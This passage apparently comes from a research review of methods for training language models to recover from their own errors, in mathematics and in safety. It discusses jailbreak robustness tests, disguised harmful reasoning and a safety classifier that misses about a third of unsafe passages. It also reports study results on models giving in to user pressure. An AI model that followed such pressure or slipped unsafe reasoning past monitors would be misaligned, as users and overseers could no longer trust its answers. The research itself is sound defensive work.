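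The tie on clean problems is even less certain. The interval extends about 14 points in either direction, so training on wrong starts could still have made the model noticeably worse at these problems. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that their error bars overlap and that they can't draw strong conclusions about the effect of wrong starts.

The researchers suggest that reasoning errors are more useful for training than calculation errors, because the model has to judge whether a step is logical instead of just recalculating. This is plausible, but the evidence is a difference of two problems out of 100 (23 compared with 21). The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, which could easily produce a gap that small.

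The training was also much lighter than RECAP's. It ran for 150 steps and sampled only two rollouts per prompt, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when both rollouts get the same reward. If a model recovers from a wrong start 20% of the time, the two rewards will differ only 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. With 16 rollouts, as in RECAP, there would be both a success and a failure about 97% of the time. The small improvement may therefore be due more to too little training than to a limit of the method.

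Even the best mathematics model solved only 24 problems from a wrong start, compared with 41 without one, while RECAP's models were almost as safe with a wrong start as without one. The final scores don't show whether the mathematics model corrected the wrong step or started again. Its prompt also included an instruction to correct any errors it noticed, so the test doesn't show how often it would do so without that instruction.

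## Starting training from the model's own failed attempts

In use, a model has to correct its own mistakes, which may differ from another model's and change during training. Two methods from 2026, one in mathematics and one in safety, start training from the model's own failed attempts. Both made models better at recovering from bad starts, but neither result shows that a model's own errors work better than errors from other sources. In the closest comparison in mathematics, errors from other sources worked better.

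The idea goes back to imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) noted that one mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never met, where it makes more mistakes. Their method, DAgger, therefore collects the expert's advice on situations the learner itself reaches. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applied the same principle to a search model that finds the passages needed for a question one after another. Wrong passages the model had already picked lowered its accuracy by 11.3 points after ordinary training, but by only 2.2 points after training on situations it had reached itself.

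### Making easy problems hard again

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, worked with problems that a model already solves nearly every time. GRPO learns very little from these, because nearly all the rollouts earn the same reward. But the model still fails occasionally, and the researchers used those failures to make the problems harder. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on problems from the MATH training set:

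1. The model attempts each of 7,500 problems 128 times. The researchers keep the 2,147 problems that it solves 121 to 127 times.
2. They take one failed attempt at each problem and cut it at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
3. The model continues 32 times from each cut, which gives a success rate for each one.
4. The researchers keep the cut with a success rate closest to 50%.
5. The model trains with a variant of GRPO, always continuing from the part of the failed attempt that they kept. It earns 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

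The researchers mask the failed text during training. They measure how much harm the text does, whereas Chen and colleagues cut every failed solution in half. The text need not contain an outright error.

They aim for 50% because rewards then vary the most. If a model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of a reward of 1 or 0 is:

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p))

This is about 0.22 at a success rate of 95% and 0.5 at 50%. In GRPO, it also equals the total advantage of a problem's successful rollouts divided by the number of all its rollouts. At 95%, each success has an advantage of 0.05 / 0.218, or about 0.23, and 95% of the rollouts succeed, which gives 0.22. At 50%, each success has an advantage of 1 and half of the rollouts succeed, which gives 0.5. The failures' advantages add up to the same amount with the opposite sign. The same problem therefore has more than twice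 as much influence on training when the model starts from the failed attempt.

Many of the problems were even easier. If a model solves a problem 127 times out of 128, the standard deviation is only 0.09, and all 16 rollouts in a training group will succeed about 88% of the time. When they do, the model has nothing to learn from that group.

### Results on ordinary problems

Kim and colleagues tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, from MATH500 to harder competition problems, without inserting any text.

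| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 easy problems | 40.7% |
| The same problems from failed attempts | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

Starting from failed attempts let the model learn from problems that were otherwise useless for training, and it also improved on problems without a wrong start. But the last row suggests that much of the improvement came from practice at the right difficulty rather than at recovery. The new problems, which the model solved about half the time, helped almost as much. When the researchers allowed longer responses during training on these problems, accuracy reached 44.4%.

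Where the failed attempts were cut made little difference. Aiming for a success rate of 25% or 75% gave averages of 44.2% and 43.9%, and cutting every failed attempt in half gave 44.3%. This is somewhat surprising, because success can change abruptly along a failed attempt. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found, in examples from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 problems, that the model usually recovered from early cuts, but that its success rate dropped sharply at some later point and stayed low after it. Cutting at the middle presumably gives some starts that are easy to recover from and others that are nearly hopeless, and this mixture seems to work about as well as starts of matched difficulty.

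It also takes much less compute. The model generated 3.32 billion tokens to find the easy problems and their failures, and another 1.94 billion to choose the cuts. Kim and colleagues estimate that sampling more selectively would reduce these figures to 0.64 billion and 0.11 billion.

### The cost when the start is right

To test recovery itself, the researchers used 131 MATH500 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong attempts and the first 30% of one of its right attempts.

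| Training | No start supplied | From a wrong attempt | From a right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% (−12.0) | 70.3% (+20.0) |
| Easy problems | 51.9% | 38.8% (−13.1) | 68.4% (+16.5) |
| Medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% (−16.9) | 72.2% (+19.1) |
| Failed attempts, cut at 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% (−6.5) | 65.5% (+12.1) |
| Failed attempts, cut in half | 52.9% | 49.6% (−3.3) | 65.2% (+12.3) |

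The model trained on medium problems was about as accurate overall as the models trained on failed attempts, but a wrong start lowered its accuracy the most. Being better at math therefore doesn't automatically make a model better at recovering from a wrong start. This is the clearest evidence that training on failed attempts teaches recovery specifically.

This training may not teach the model to distinguish good reasoning from bad. Compared with the original model, the model trained on attempts cut at 50% success lost 46% less from a wrong start, but it also gained 40% less from a right one. A model that simply relied less on any text already in its output would show much the same pattern. The model trained on attempts cut in half looks better by this measure, because its loss shrank by nearly three-quarters and its gain by less than two-fifths.

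Kim and colleagues call the trade-off mild, but how much it matters depends on how often the supplied start is wrong. The trained model does better than the original only if more than about 36% of the starts are wrong, based on the figures for cuts at 50% success. All of its training prompts contained part of a failed attempt, so it never practiced sticking with a sound one.

The comparison is also imperfect because each model continued its own attempts, and training may have changed the mistakes themselves, for example by making them easier to recover from. With one wrong attempt for each of 131 problems, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

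### A second round with fresh failures

Accuracy peaked at 44.5% after 600 training steps, and another 600 steps on the same failed attempts didn't improve it. Kim and colleagues therefore went back to the model from step 600, sampled 128 new attempts at each problem and built a new training set from the ones that failed. Training on this set for 600 steps raised the average to 45.0%, or 44.8% with every attempt cut in half.

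This fits the idea that old failures become less useful as the model changes, but the evidence is weak. The better version's whole gain came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, where accuracy rose from 33.1% to 35.7%. Combined scores on the other four benchmarks fell slightly. A first-round model trained on cuts at 25% success had already reached 35.5% on AIME 2024, so the second round may have added little beyond normal variation between runs.

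### Collecting unsafe reasoning during training

Zhang and colleagues' method, Self-ReSET, trains a model to recover from its own unsafe reasoning, and it refreshes these failures continuously instead of in rounds. At each training step, the model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, then labels every token of the reasoning according to whether the text so far is safe.

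If the classifier flags two tokens in a row, the training program cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token. It saves the request and the reasoning up to that point in a buffer, a temporary store of training cases. Later rollouts start from these cases, and the program uses ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty. The buffer holds 256 cases and discards the oldest when full, so the model mostly practises on recent failures. The program doesn't save new failures from rollouts that began with a saved case, which stops errors from building on one another.

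As in RECAP, the reward depends only on the final response. The reward is 1 for a safe response to a harmful request or a helpful response to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

In one example, a user asks for a puzzle whose solution is a way to fool a breathalyser. The original model looks for a method and gives one. The trained model first writes that the request is concerning, then starts to excuse it by suggesting that the user may be a student. It then writes that the wording resembles a trick, describes how someone could misuse the answer, and refuses. Nobody inserted any of this reasoning, so the model produced both the lapse and the correction itself, at least in what it wrote.

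### Results against RECAP

Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with RECAP, using their own version of RECAP because the original code was not available. They used a distilled Qwen model to generate RECAP's unsafe starts, and it was also one of the three models they trained. The table shows how often each model responded safely to two sets of jailbreaks.

| Model | Writer of RECAP's unsafe starts | WildJailbreak, RECAP | WildJailbreak, Self-ReSET | Fortress, RECAP | Fortress, Self-ReSET |
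|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | The same model, before training | 74.9% | 91.3% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | Distilled Qwen | 93.0% | 94.6% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled Qwen | 80.2% | 95.1% | 62.5% | 77.2% |

Self-ReSET was safer in every case. All three models were also at least as helpful on harmless requests as they were with RECAP, so the added safety didn't come from refusing more. For the distilled models, the two methods were much closer on undisguised harmful requests.

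In the first row, RECAP's unsafe starts for the distilled Qwen model were also the model's own errors, sampled before training, yet Self-ReSET's advantage on WildJailbreak was largest there, at 16.4 points. The difference between own and outside errors can't explain that gap, so these results support training on a model's own errors less strongly than they seem to. Possible causes include the freshness of Self-ReSET's errors, its cutting the reasoning at the first unsafe point instead of after 500 words, and its starting from stored failures whenever it has any.

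In another test, the researchers inserted unsafe reasoning of different lengths, taken from the models' own responses to jailbreaks. With 50 tokens inserted, the distilled Qwen model responded safely 74.8% of the time after Self-ReSET and 38.9% after RECAP. With the full reasoning inserted, the rates fell to 39.7% and 14.5%. For Qwen3-8B with Self-ReSET, the rate fell only from 87.7% to 81.1%. This test resembles Self-ReSET's training, which gives that method an advantage.

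A harder test gave the models reasoning from an outside source that hid a harmful purpose behind harmless-looking steps. Self-ReSET raised safe responses to 23.5% for the distilled Qwen model and 37% for the distilled Llama model, compared with 2.0% and 10.5% for RECAP. Practice on a model's own errors therefore helped it handle unfamiliar ones, but most responses were still unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the recovery rate, which is how often a model gave a safe response after the classifier had flagged its reasoning. Self-ReSET raised this rate well above RECAP's. As with RECAP, though, a model could reach a safe response by disregarding its reasoning instead of correcting it, and the recovery rate counts both.

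### What the experiments leave out, and what the classifier misses

The researchers varied the number of training prompts and found that Self-ReSET needed less data to become safer than plain reinforcement learning. They did not vary the buffer of stored failures. Testing a version that never discarded old cases would show whether it matters that the failures are recent, and testing one that stored another model's failures would show whether it matters that they are the model's own. Without these comparisons, the results support the method as a whole but not any one part of it.

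Self-ReSET also depends on the classifier to find the failures. Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,935 partial passages of reasoning, using GPT-4o's judgement as the standard. When the classifier flagged a passage, it was right 94.2% of the time, but it missed 904 unsafe passages, about 35% of all the unsafe ones. Requiring more flagged tokens in a row slightly reduced false alarms but increased misses.

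The model therefore gets no practice recovering from the unsafe reasoning that is hardest for the classifier to detect, though the reward can still discourage that reasoning if it leads to an unsafe response. A related classifier supplied the reward, but different models judged the final tests, so the gains don't come only from satisfying the training classifier. Failure-prefix conditioning doesn't need a classifier, because a program can check a mathematical answer and the model's own success rate shows where an attempt went wrong.

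### Own errors against outside errors

The most direct comparison comes from Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on MATH problems, starting each rollout from part of a wrong solution and masking that part. After each step, they adjusted how much of the wrong solution the model would see next time:

new share = old share + 0.2 × (recovery rate − 0.75)

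If the model sees 30% of a wrong solution and all 16 rollouts recover, the share rises to 35%. If only 8 recover, it falls to 25%. The share can't exceed 50%. The researchers then changed the source of the wrong starts:

| Source of the wrong starts | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6% |
| Random tokens | 40.5% |
| The model's own errors from before training | 40.7% |
| Errors of a smaller, weaker model | 42.2% |

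Inserting errors from outside the model worked best, and inserting the model's own errors worked barely better than inserting random tokens. A separate measurement suggests why. When the researchers always inserted 20% of a wrong solution, the model's own errors lowered its accuracy by 14.9 points on average, compared with 6.9 for a weaker model's errors. But the effect of its own errors faded quickly during training. Between steps 1,000 and 1,200, they lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points, while the weaker model's errors still lowered it by 3.9.

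This is evidence only against using a fixed set of the model's own errors, because Xu and colleagues didn't test fresh ones. The difference between sources was also smaller than the effect of controlling difficulty. Adjusting the share shown for each problem raised the average by 2.1 points over always showing 20%, while replacing the model's own errors with outside ones raised it by 1.5. A source of errors may therefore do well mainly because it keeps the problems at a useful level of difficulty.

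RECAP's success with unsafe reasoning from another model family suggests that training can start from another model's text. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, found that a Llama model learned hard problems about equally well from the beginnings of its own correct solutions and from those of a Qwen model. That experiment used correct beginnings instead of errors, so it shows only that text from another model need not prevent learning.

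These experiments give some reason to prefer a model's fresh errors to its old ones, but no good reason to prefer its own errors to those from other sources. To settle the question, researchers would need to train copies of the same model starting from its fresh errors, its old errors and errors from other sources, all equally hard to recover from.

### Who supplies the correction

When training starts from a model's own mistake, a teacher model can help supply the correction. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's next-token probabilities. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, used distillation to train models on interactive tasks, with a teacher that had extra guidance. Letting the student act and then having the teacher write the next action gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. It also gave the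 best recovery from student errors in the three tasks where they tested recovery.

When the student also wrote the start of the next action, the results were the worst in all 12. The teacher then had to continue the student's text, which often led it to a less useful action. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a similar risk in distillation from incorrect partial solutions, where the teacher's predictions may reinforce the error. Reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because it rewards only continuations that reach the right answer.

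But a reward can't reinforce a correction that the model never produces. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by distillation on its own attempts at simulated household tasks. Failures after a decisive mistake fell only from 51% to 49% of tasks, while other failures fell much further. At every decisive mistake they examined, the model gave the best action a probability below 1% even after training, so a group of eight rollouts would rarely include it.

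Supplying corrections as examples doesn't reliably solve this either. In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that training models on verified corrections made them better at predicting those corrections but no better at recovering from the errors. Failure-prefix conditioning avoids this difficulty by choosing starting points from which the model already recovers about half the time, so it gives little practice on mistakes the model can't yet recover from.

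## Varying whether the starting answer is right

If trainers plant only wrong answers, a model can learn to reject planted answers without reading the question. Planting correct answers too can remove this shortcut, but only in the right proportion. The fullest test of this approach used claims attributed to other people, so it doesn't show whether the training would work on a model's own earlier answers.

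### The always-switch shortcut

If a question has two options and the planted answer is always wrong, a model that always switches scores 100% without reading the question, while a model that tries to solve it might score 80%. If the planted answer is right half the time, always switching and always keeping it both score 50%, so a model has to work out the answer to do better.

On four-option questions, a model that always switches away from the planted answer without checking it has to guess among the other three. If the planted answer is right half the time, the model scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 17%.

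| Options | Planted answers that are right | Always keeps | Always switches | Solves the question 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | Half | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | None | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 4 | Half | 50% | 17% | 80% |
| 4 | A quarter | 25% | 25% | 80% |

A planted answer that is right half the time gives no hint about which option is right only if the question has two options. With four options, it is three times as likely to be right as any other option, so a model that is unsure should keep it. For a question with k options, the planted answer gives no hint if it is right 1/k of the time.

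Open-ended questions such as 17 × 24 have no fixed number of options. If a model solves a set of problems 30% of the time and half of the planted answers are right, it scores higher by copying them than by solving the problems. Right and wrong starting answers also need to look alike, or the model may learn to recognise the wrong ones by their style. Planting only right answers teaches the model little, as RECAP's test with safe reasoning showed.

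### Making other people's claims uninformative

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues (2023) with the idea of separating a user's opinion from the truth in training data. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen3 models two-option questions with an added claim such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim supported the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

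They trained with GRPO on 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. Leaving out a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Claim | Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong, as claimed | −0.5 |
| Right | Right, as claimed | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.3 |

Wang and colleagues gave no bonus for agreeing with a right claim, to avoid teaching the model to follow every claim. But the even split between right and wrong claims already discourages that. Always following the claim earns 0.25 on average, and would earn only 0.5 if agreeing with a right claim earned a bonus of the same size. Always opposing the claim earns 0.6, and answering every question correctly earns 1.25.

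The rewards therefore slightly favor opposing the claim. If a model thinks the claim is right with probability p, the expected reward is p − 0.5(1 − p) for following it and 1.5(1 − p) − 0.3p for opposing it. Following is better only if p is above about 61%. This applies to the version of GRPO in the paper, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would cancel out the bonuses and penalties, because each question has only two possible rewards apart from formatting.

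When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on wrong claims, it learned the shortcut. The share of its answers that stayed the same rose from 63.6% to 84.2% after a wrong claim but fell from 90.4% to 71.2% after a right one. With balanced claims, the shares were 80.0% after a wrong claim and 89.7% after a right one. Balanced claims were not enough without the extra bonuses and penalties, since only 65.8% of answers then stayed the same after a wrong claim, barely more than before training.

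### Results on new kinds of claim

The researchers tested the model on 432 questions from other subjects. They also tried claims of authority, such as "Field experts recommend option X", which had not appeared in training. Without any claim, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.4%.

| Claim | Accuracy with a right claim, before → after | Accuracy with a wrong claim, before → after | Gap between them, before → after |
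|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | 83.8% → 91.9% | 70.1% → 83.3% | 13.7 → 8.6 points |
| Authority | 82.5% → 87.9% | 73.1% → 75.6% | 9.4 → 12.3 points |

The model became less sensitive to majority claims, but its higher accuracy with authority claims seems to come from better answers overall. The accuracy gap between right and wrong authority claims grew. In a separate test, true expert endorsements raised accuracy by 7.3 points before training and 12.7 points after. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model hasn't become too sceptical. That is reasonable, but it also means the model still relies on such claims.

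The evidence of transfer is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy rose from 19.9% to 38.3% with wrong authority claims, but by only 3.4 points without claims. However, 38.3% is still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

The largest reported gain, from 45.9% to 85.0%, was on questions with irrelevant personal details added. This result is doubtful because the original model's accuracy figures are the same for the validation and test questions, which suggests a copying error. The training didn't help with a bias towards the option listed first, and accuracy when the right answer came second fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

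Wang and colleagues also compared the reasoning with that of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. In a sample of 50 outputs, the fine-tuned model's reasoning included a statement of independence from other people's opinions 89% of the time, but an explicit check only 12% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 72% and 91%. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught mostly the wording of independent judgement, though the two methods differed in several other ways.

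### Whether this extends to the model's own answer

In these experiments, the claim always came from other people and appeared in the question. The model had not yet answered, so the results don't show whether it would reconsider an answer of its own.

Training a model to discount other people's claims could make it less likely to change its own answers. Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice, but it was also too likely to keep answers that were visibly its own. This training addresses only the first problem.

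The model's own answers are also usually better than chance. If it gets 80% of questions right, its earlier answer is useful evidence. Researchers could still plant equal numbers of right and wrong answers in the model's own output on two-option questions. That would teach the model to check the answer, but it might then doubt its own answers too much in ordinary use.

### Training against choice-supportive bias

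*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* studies the model's own choices, but measures how the model describes them. Choice-supportive bias here means remembering or describing a chosen option more favourably than a rejected one.

The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each on 2,500 examples it had generated. In 2,000 of them, the model assessed the same features once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one, so, as with balanced claims, the label gives no information about the right assessment. The other 500 examples were questions that the model had to answer from the stated facts.

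In one test, GPT-4o-mini chose among five options with ten features each, then had to say which option each feature belonged to. Before training, it placed 66.1% of positive features correctly for chosen options and 34.0% for rejected ones. After training, it placed 46.6% and 53.4% correctly. The average stayed at 50%, so its memory became more even but no more accurate.

In another test, the model explained neutral features of each option, and GPT-4o rated the explanations from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable). The average rating of GPT-4o-mini's explanations fell from 1.76 to 0.13 for chosen options and rose from −2.54 to −0.10 for rejected ones. Across the four models, the bias fell by 81.5% in the memory test and 94.3% in the explanation test. Both kinds of example mattered, since training only on the paired assessments increased the memory bias by 20.5%.

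The training examples closely resembled the tests, and each test had only 50 trials per model. The choices had no right answer, and the model never had to reconsider them. A model could describe its choice fairly and still fail to abandon a wrong answer.

### Resisting pressure and responding to evidence

A model that never changes its answer resists every unsupported objection but also ignores good evidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, separate these into two requirements. Pressure independence means that an answer stays the same when someone merely pushes for another one:

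P(answer | pressure, evidence, question) = P(answer | evidence, question)

Evidence responsiveness means that the answer differs when the evidence supports the opposite conclusion:

P(answer | pressure, evidence A, question) ≠ P(answer | pressure, evidence B, question)

For example, a user might claim to be a Nobel laureate and insist that a universal basic income reduces poverty. The model should answer as it would have without that claim, and its answer should depend on whether the supplied studies support the policy.

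Mohsin and colleagues trained models with separate rewards for several behaviours, then removed one reward at a time. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Drift measures how much answers under weak and strong pressure contradict each other, and separation measures how much answers contradict each other when the evidence is reversed.

| Training | Drift (lower is better) | Separation (higher is better) |
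|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 0.031 | 0.421 |
| No reward for resisting pressure | 0.155 | 0.408 |
| No reward for adopting the position the evidence supports | 0.037 | 0.243 |

Removing either reward mainly harmed the behaviour it targeted, so a model can meet one requirement while failing the other. The evidence that the full method improves resistance is weaker. On factual questions, drift was already 0.030 before training, rose to 0.143 after an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, and fell back to 0.031 after reinforcement learning. The method did transfer to another test, where a user suggests a wrong answer. It reduced agreement with the suggestion by about 16 points in each of five models, but more than half of the answers still followed it.

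Training a model only to resist pressure can make it worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used preference pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B to keep right answers when a user suggested a wrong one. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown a note with supporting evidence. Training on both behaviours together avoided the drop in corrections on this dataset, but each of the four models they tested still failed to improve at both on at least one of four datasets.

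Methods that leave the model's weights unchanged can have the same problem. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, tested Qwen3.5-9B with unsupported claims, passages containing information, and both at once. Filtering the prompt reduced how often the model followed a user's claim from 24.5% to 9.3%, but it also reduced how often the model followed the passage from 50.5% to 31.3%. Their own method asks the model to identify the claim and the relevant information, then shifts its attention from the claim to the information. With this method, the model followed the claim 6.0% of the time and the passage 60.2% of the time, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But the conflicting passages were deliberately false, so these rates measure how readily the model follows a text, not how well it judges whether the text is reliable.

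### How to measure over-revision

The total number of changed answers doesn't separate over-revision from successful correction, so *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), like Yang and colleagues, reports separate rates for right and wrong first answers. *Are You Sure?* (2023) acknowledges that a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the paper's main measure, which counts only lost accuracy.

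A simple score for whether a model discriminates between right and wrong starts is:

discrimination = share of wrong starts abandoned − share of right starts abandoned

A model that always switches its answer scores 0, as does one that always keeps it, however many options there are. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on yes/no questions, the model trained only on wrong first answers scored 0.2 points, while the model trained on both right and wrong first answers scored 41.5. Researchers should still report both shares alongside the score.

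Researchers also need to know how often answers change without any new input. Ni found that a wrong note led the model to lose 27.6% of its right answers, but 5.2% changed between runs with no advice, so the note accounted for only about 22 percentage points of the loss. Without advice, the model corrected 21.4% of its wrong answers when it answered afresh and 8.5% when it saw its earlier reasoning. After allowing for these baseline rates, seeing the earlier reasoning reduced the corrections due to a helpful note by 40 percentage points.

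Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran the same kind of control by deleting the user's objection and leaving everything else unchanged. They also planted answers that a model gave only occasionally. Most models tended to return to their usual answer, almost regardless of the user's next message. A model that abandons a planted wrong answer may therefore just be returning to its usual one.

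Scoring only the final answer also misses cases where a model abandons sound reasoning and later returns to it. Counting the extra tokens the model writes after a right start would show some of the wasted computation.

### The full set of test conditions

A complete test would give the model each question with a right answer already present, with a wrong answer present, and with no answer present. It would present each answer once as the model's own and once as someone else's. The table shows the accuracy four simple behaviours would produce on two-option questions if the model gets 80% right when no answer is present.

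| Behaviour | Own answer, right | Own answer, wrong | Someone else's, right | Someone else's, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always keeps the answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Keeps its own, rejects others' | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Ignores the answer and solves the question | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first three behaviours all average 50%, but two of them would look perfect if the test used only wrong answers from other people. A model that revises well should score above 80% when it starts from a right answer and at least 80% when it starts from a wrong one.

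The planted text should be identical under both labels and stay in the same place. Moving it between the model's output and the user's message should be tested separately, because that changes more than the apparent author. The position of advice within a prompt also matters. Ni found that a bare wrong note caused errors 10.9% of the time when it was in the system message, before the question, and 21.7% of the time when it came just after the options.

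Each condition should then come in three versions: no further message, an unsupported objection, and real evidence. The wording of the objections should vary, because its effect can differ between models. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that GPT-5 mini's answers shifted by 38.1 points when a user stated the opposite opinion but by only 4.7 when the user expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers shifted by 13.1 points after an opposite opinion and 21.7 after doubt.

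Existing training experiments cover only parts of this design. Wang and colleagues used right, wrong and absent claims, but only from other people. Kim and colleagues used right, wrong and absent starts from the model's own attempts, which showed that their training hurt performance on right starts, but they didn't vary the label. Ni's experiment comes closest to the full set, but it tested a single model without training it to revise.

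## Training models to say that their answer was wrong

Fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to admit that an answer it has just given is wrong. One method also led a model to admit hidden goals. But that effect largely depended on training the model to give false answers, and the model then gave false answers to new questions too.

### Admitting an error and fixing it

A model can retract an answer, or admit that it is wrong, without giving a better one. For example, a model might answer 398 for 17 × 24, which is 408, then add that 398 can't be right because 24 is divisible by 3 and 398 isn't.

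Conversely, a model can find the right answer without saying that its first one was wrong, as when it writes 398, recalculates and ends with "the total is 408". In an example from RECAP, a model planned to refuse a harmless request and then helped without calling the planned refusal a mistake.

It is useful for a model to say that its answer was wrong even if it doesn't give the right one, because the reader then knows not to rely on the answer. The model gets no credit for this on tests that score only the final answer.

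### How often models retract

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that three open models retracted at most 26% of the wrong answers that they could recognise as wrong when asked in a separate conversation. Questions in the WikiData set asked for a person who meets two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. Those in the Celebrity set asked for a child of a named parent, who is usually much less famous than the child.

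The researchers first sampled answers from each model, then asked it separate questions to check them. For example, if a model named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, they asked it where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these questions contradicted it, and a right answer only if the model got all of them right. They then gave the model the original question, prefilled its answer, and let it continue. A larger model judged whether the continuation retracted the answer.

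| Model | WikiData, wrong answers retracted | WikiData, retractions that were justified | Celebrity, wrong answers retracted | Celebrity, retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

When the models did retract an answer, it was usually wrong. Their main failing was that they seldom retracted at all.

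### The internal signal behind a retraction

A model might fail to retract a wrong answer because it doesn't recognize the error at that moment, or because it recognizes it but doesn't mention it. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained linear probes to separate right from wrong answers on three other question sets, then applied them to the activations just after each answer. These probes measure how the model assesses an answer already written, unlike probes that predict an answer before the reasoning starts.

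The probes predicted whether a model would retract an answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The models could state the fact that contradicted their answer when asked, but their activations often didn't reflect it as they finished the answer. Yang and Jia call the probed signal the model's momentary belief.

Steering this signal towards "wrong" at the last token of the answer made all three models retract more than 70% of answers, and steering it towards "right" reduced retractions to almost none. The belief signal therefore affects whether a model retracts, but steering it doesn't improve the model's judgement, because the retracted answers included right ones.

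This is clearest in a version of the test where the researchers added "is" after the answer, so that Llama couldn't stop there. On WikiData, which has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the published rates imply the following:

| Llama 3.1 8B, with "is" added | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.4% | 12.1% | 45 points |
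| Steered towards "wrong" | 97.2% | 96.2% | 1 point |

Adding "is" had raised Llama's retraction rate on WikiData from 25.8% to 57.4%. Without it, Llama had ended its reply straight after the answer 74% of the time, so stopping too early was much of the problem, as in Tsui's experiments with "Wait". But early stopping doesn't explain every case. Adding "is" made no difference on Celebrity, and Qwen almost never stopped early on WikiData but still retracted only 11% of its wrong answers there.

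Yang and Jia also looked for the part of the model that the signal acts through. Attention determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token and what information it takes from that token. The researchers copied each of these from a steered Llama into an unsteered one. Copying the attention weights raised retractions of wrong answers on WikiData only from 57.4% to 59.4%, while copying the information raised them to 97.8%. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents the answer, and much less by making it pay more attention to the answer.

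### What fine-tuning adds

Yang and Jia then fine-tuned Llama on answers followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The table shows the results on new questions of the same kinds. The figures for right answers are again calculated from the published rates.

| Question set | Wrong answers retracted, before → after | Right answers retracted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
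|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData | 25.8% → 84.5% | 2.8% → 23.6% | 23 → 61 points |
| Celebrity | 14.8% → 90.3% | 4.4% → 10.2% | 10 → 80 points |

Training made the model much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the trained model also rejected nearly a quarter of its right answers on WikiData. Part of the gain probably comes from the format, since the model now judges each answer after giving it and no longer has to start a retraction unprompted.

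Fine-tuning also seems to change more than the model's wording. The original probes separated right from wrong answers better than before. The original steering direction still worked, and using it to steer the model towards "right" cut retractions of wrong answers on WikiData from 84.5% to 28.5%.

These results cover short factual answers from models that don't reason at length. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because they already retract often. In a small test on school mathematics, steering Llama towards "wrong" at the point of a mistake led it to the right final answer in 20% of cases.

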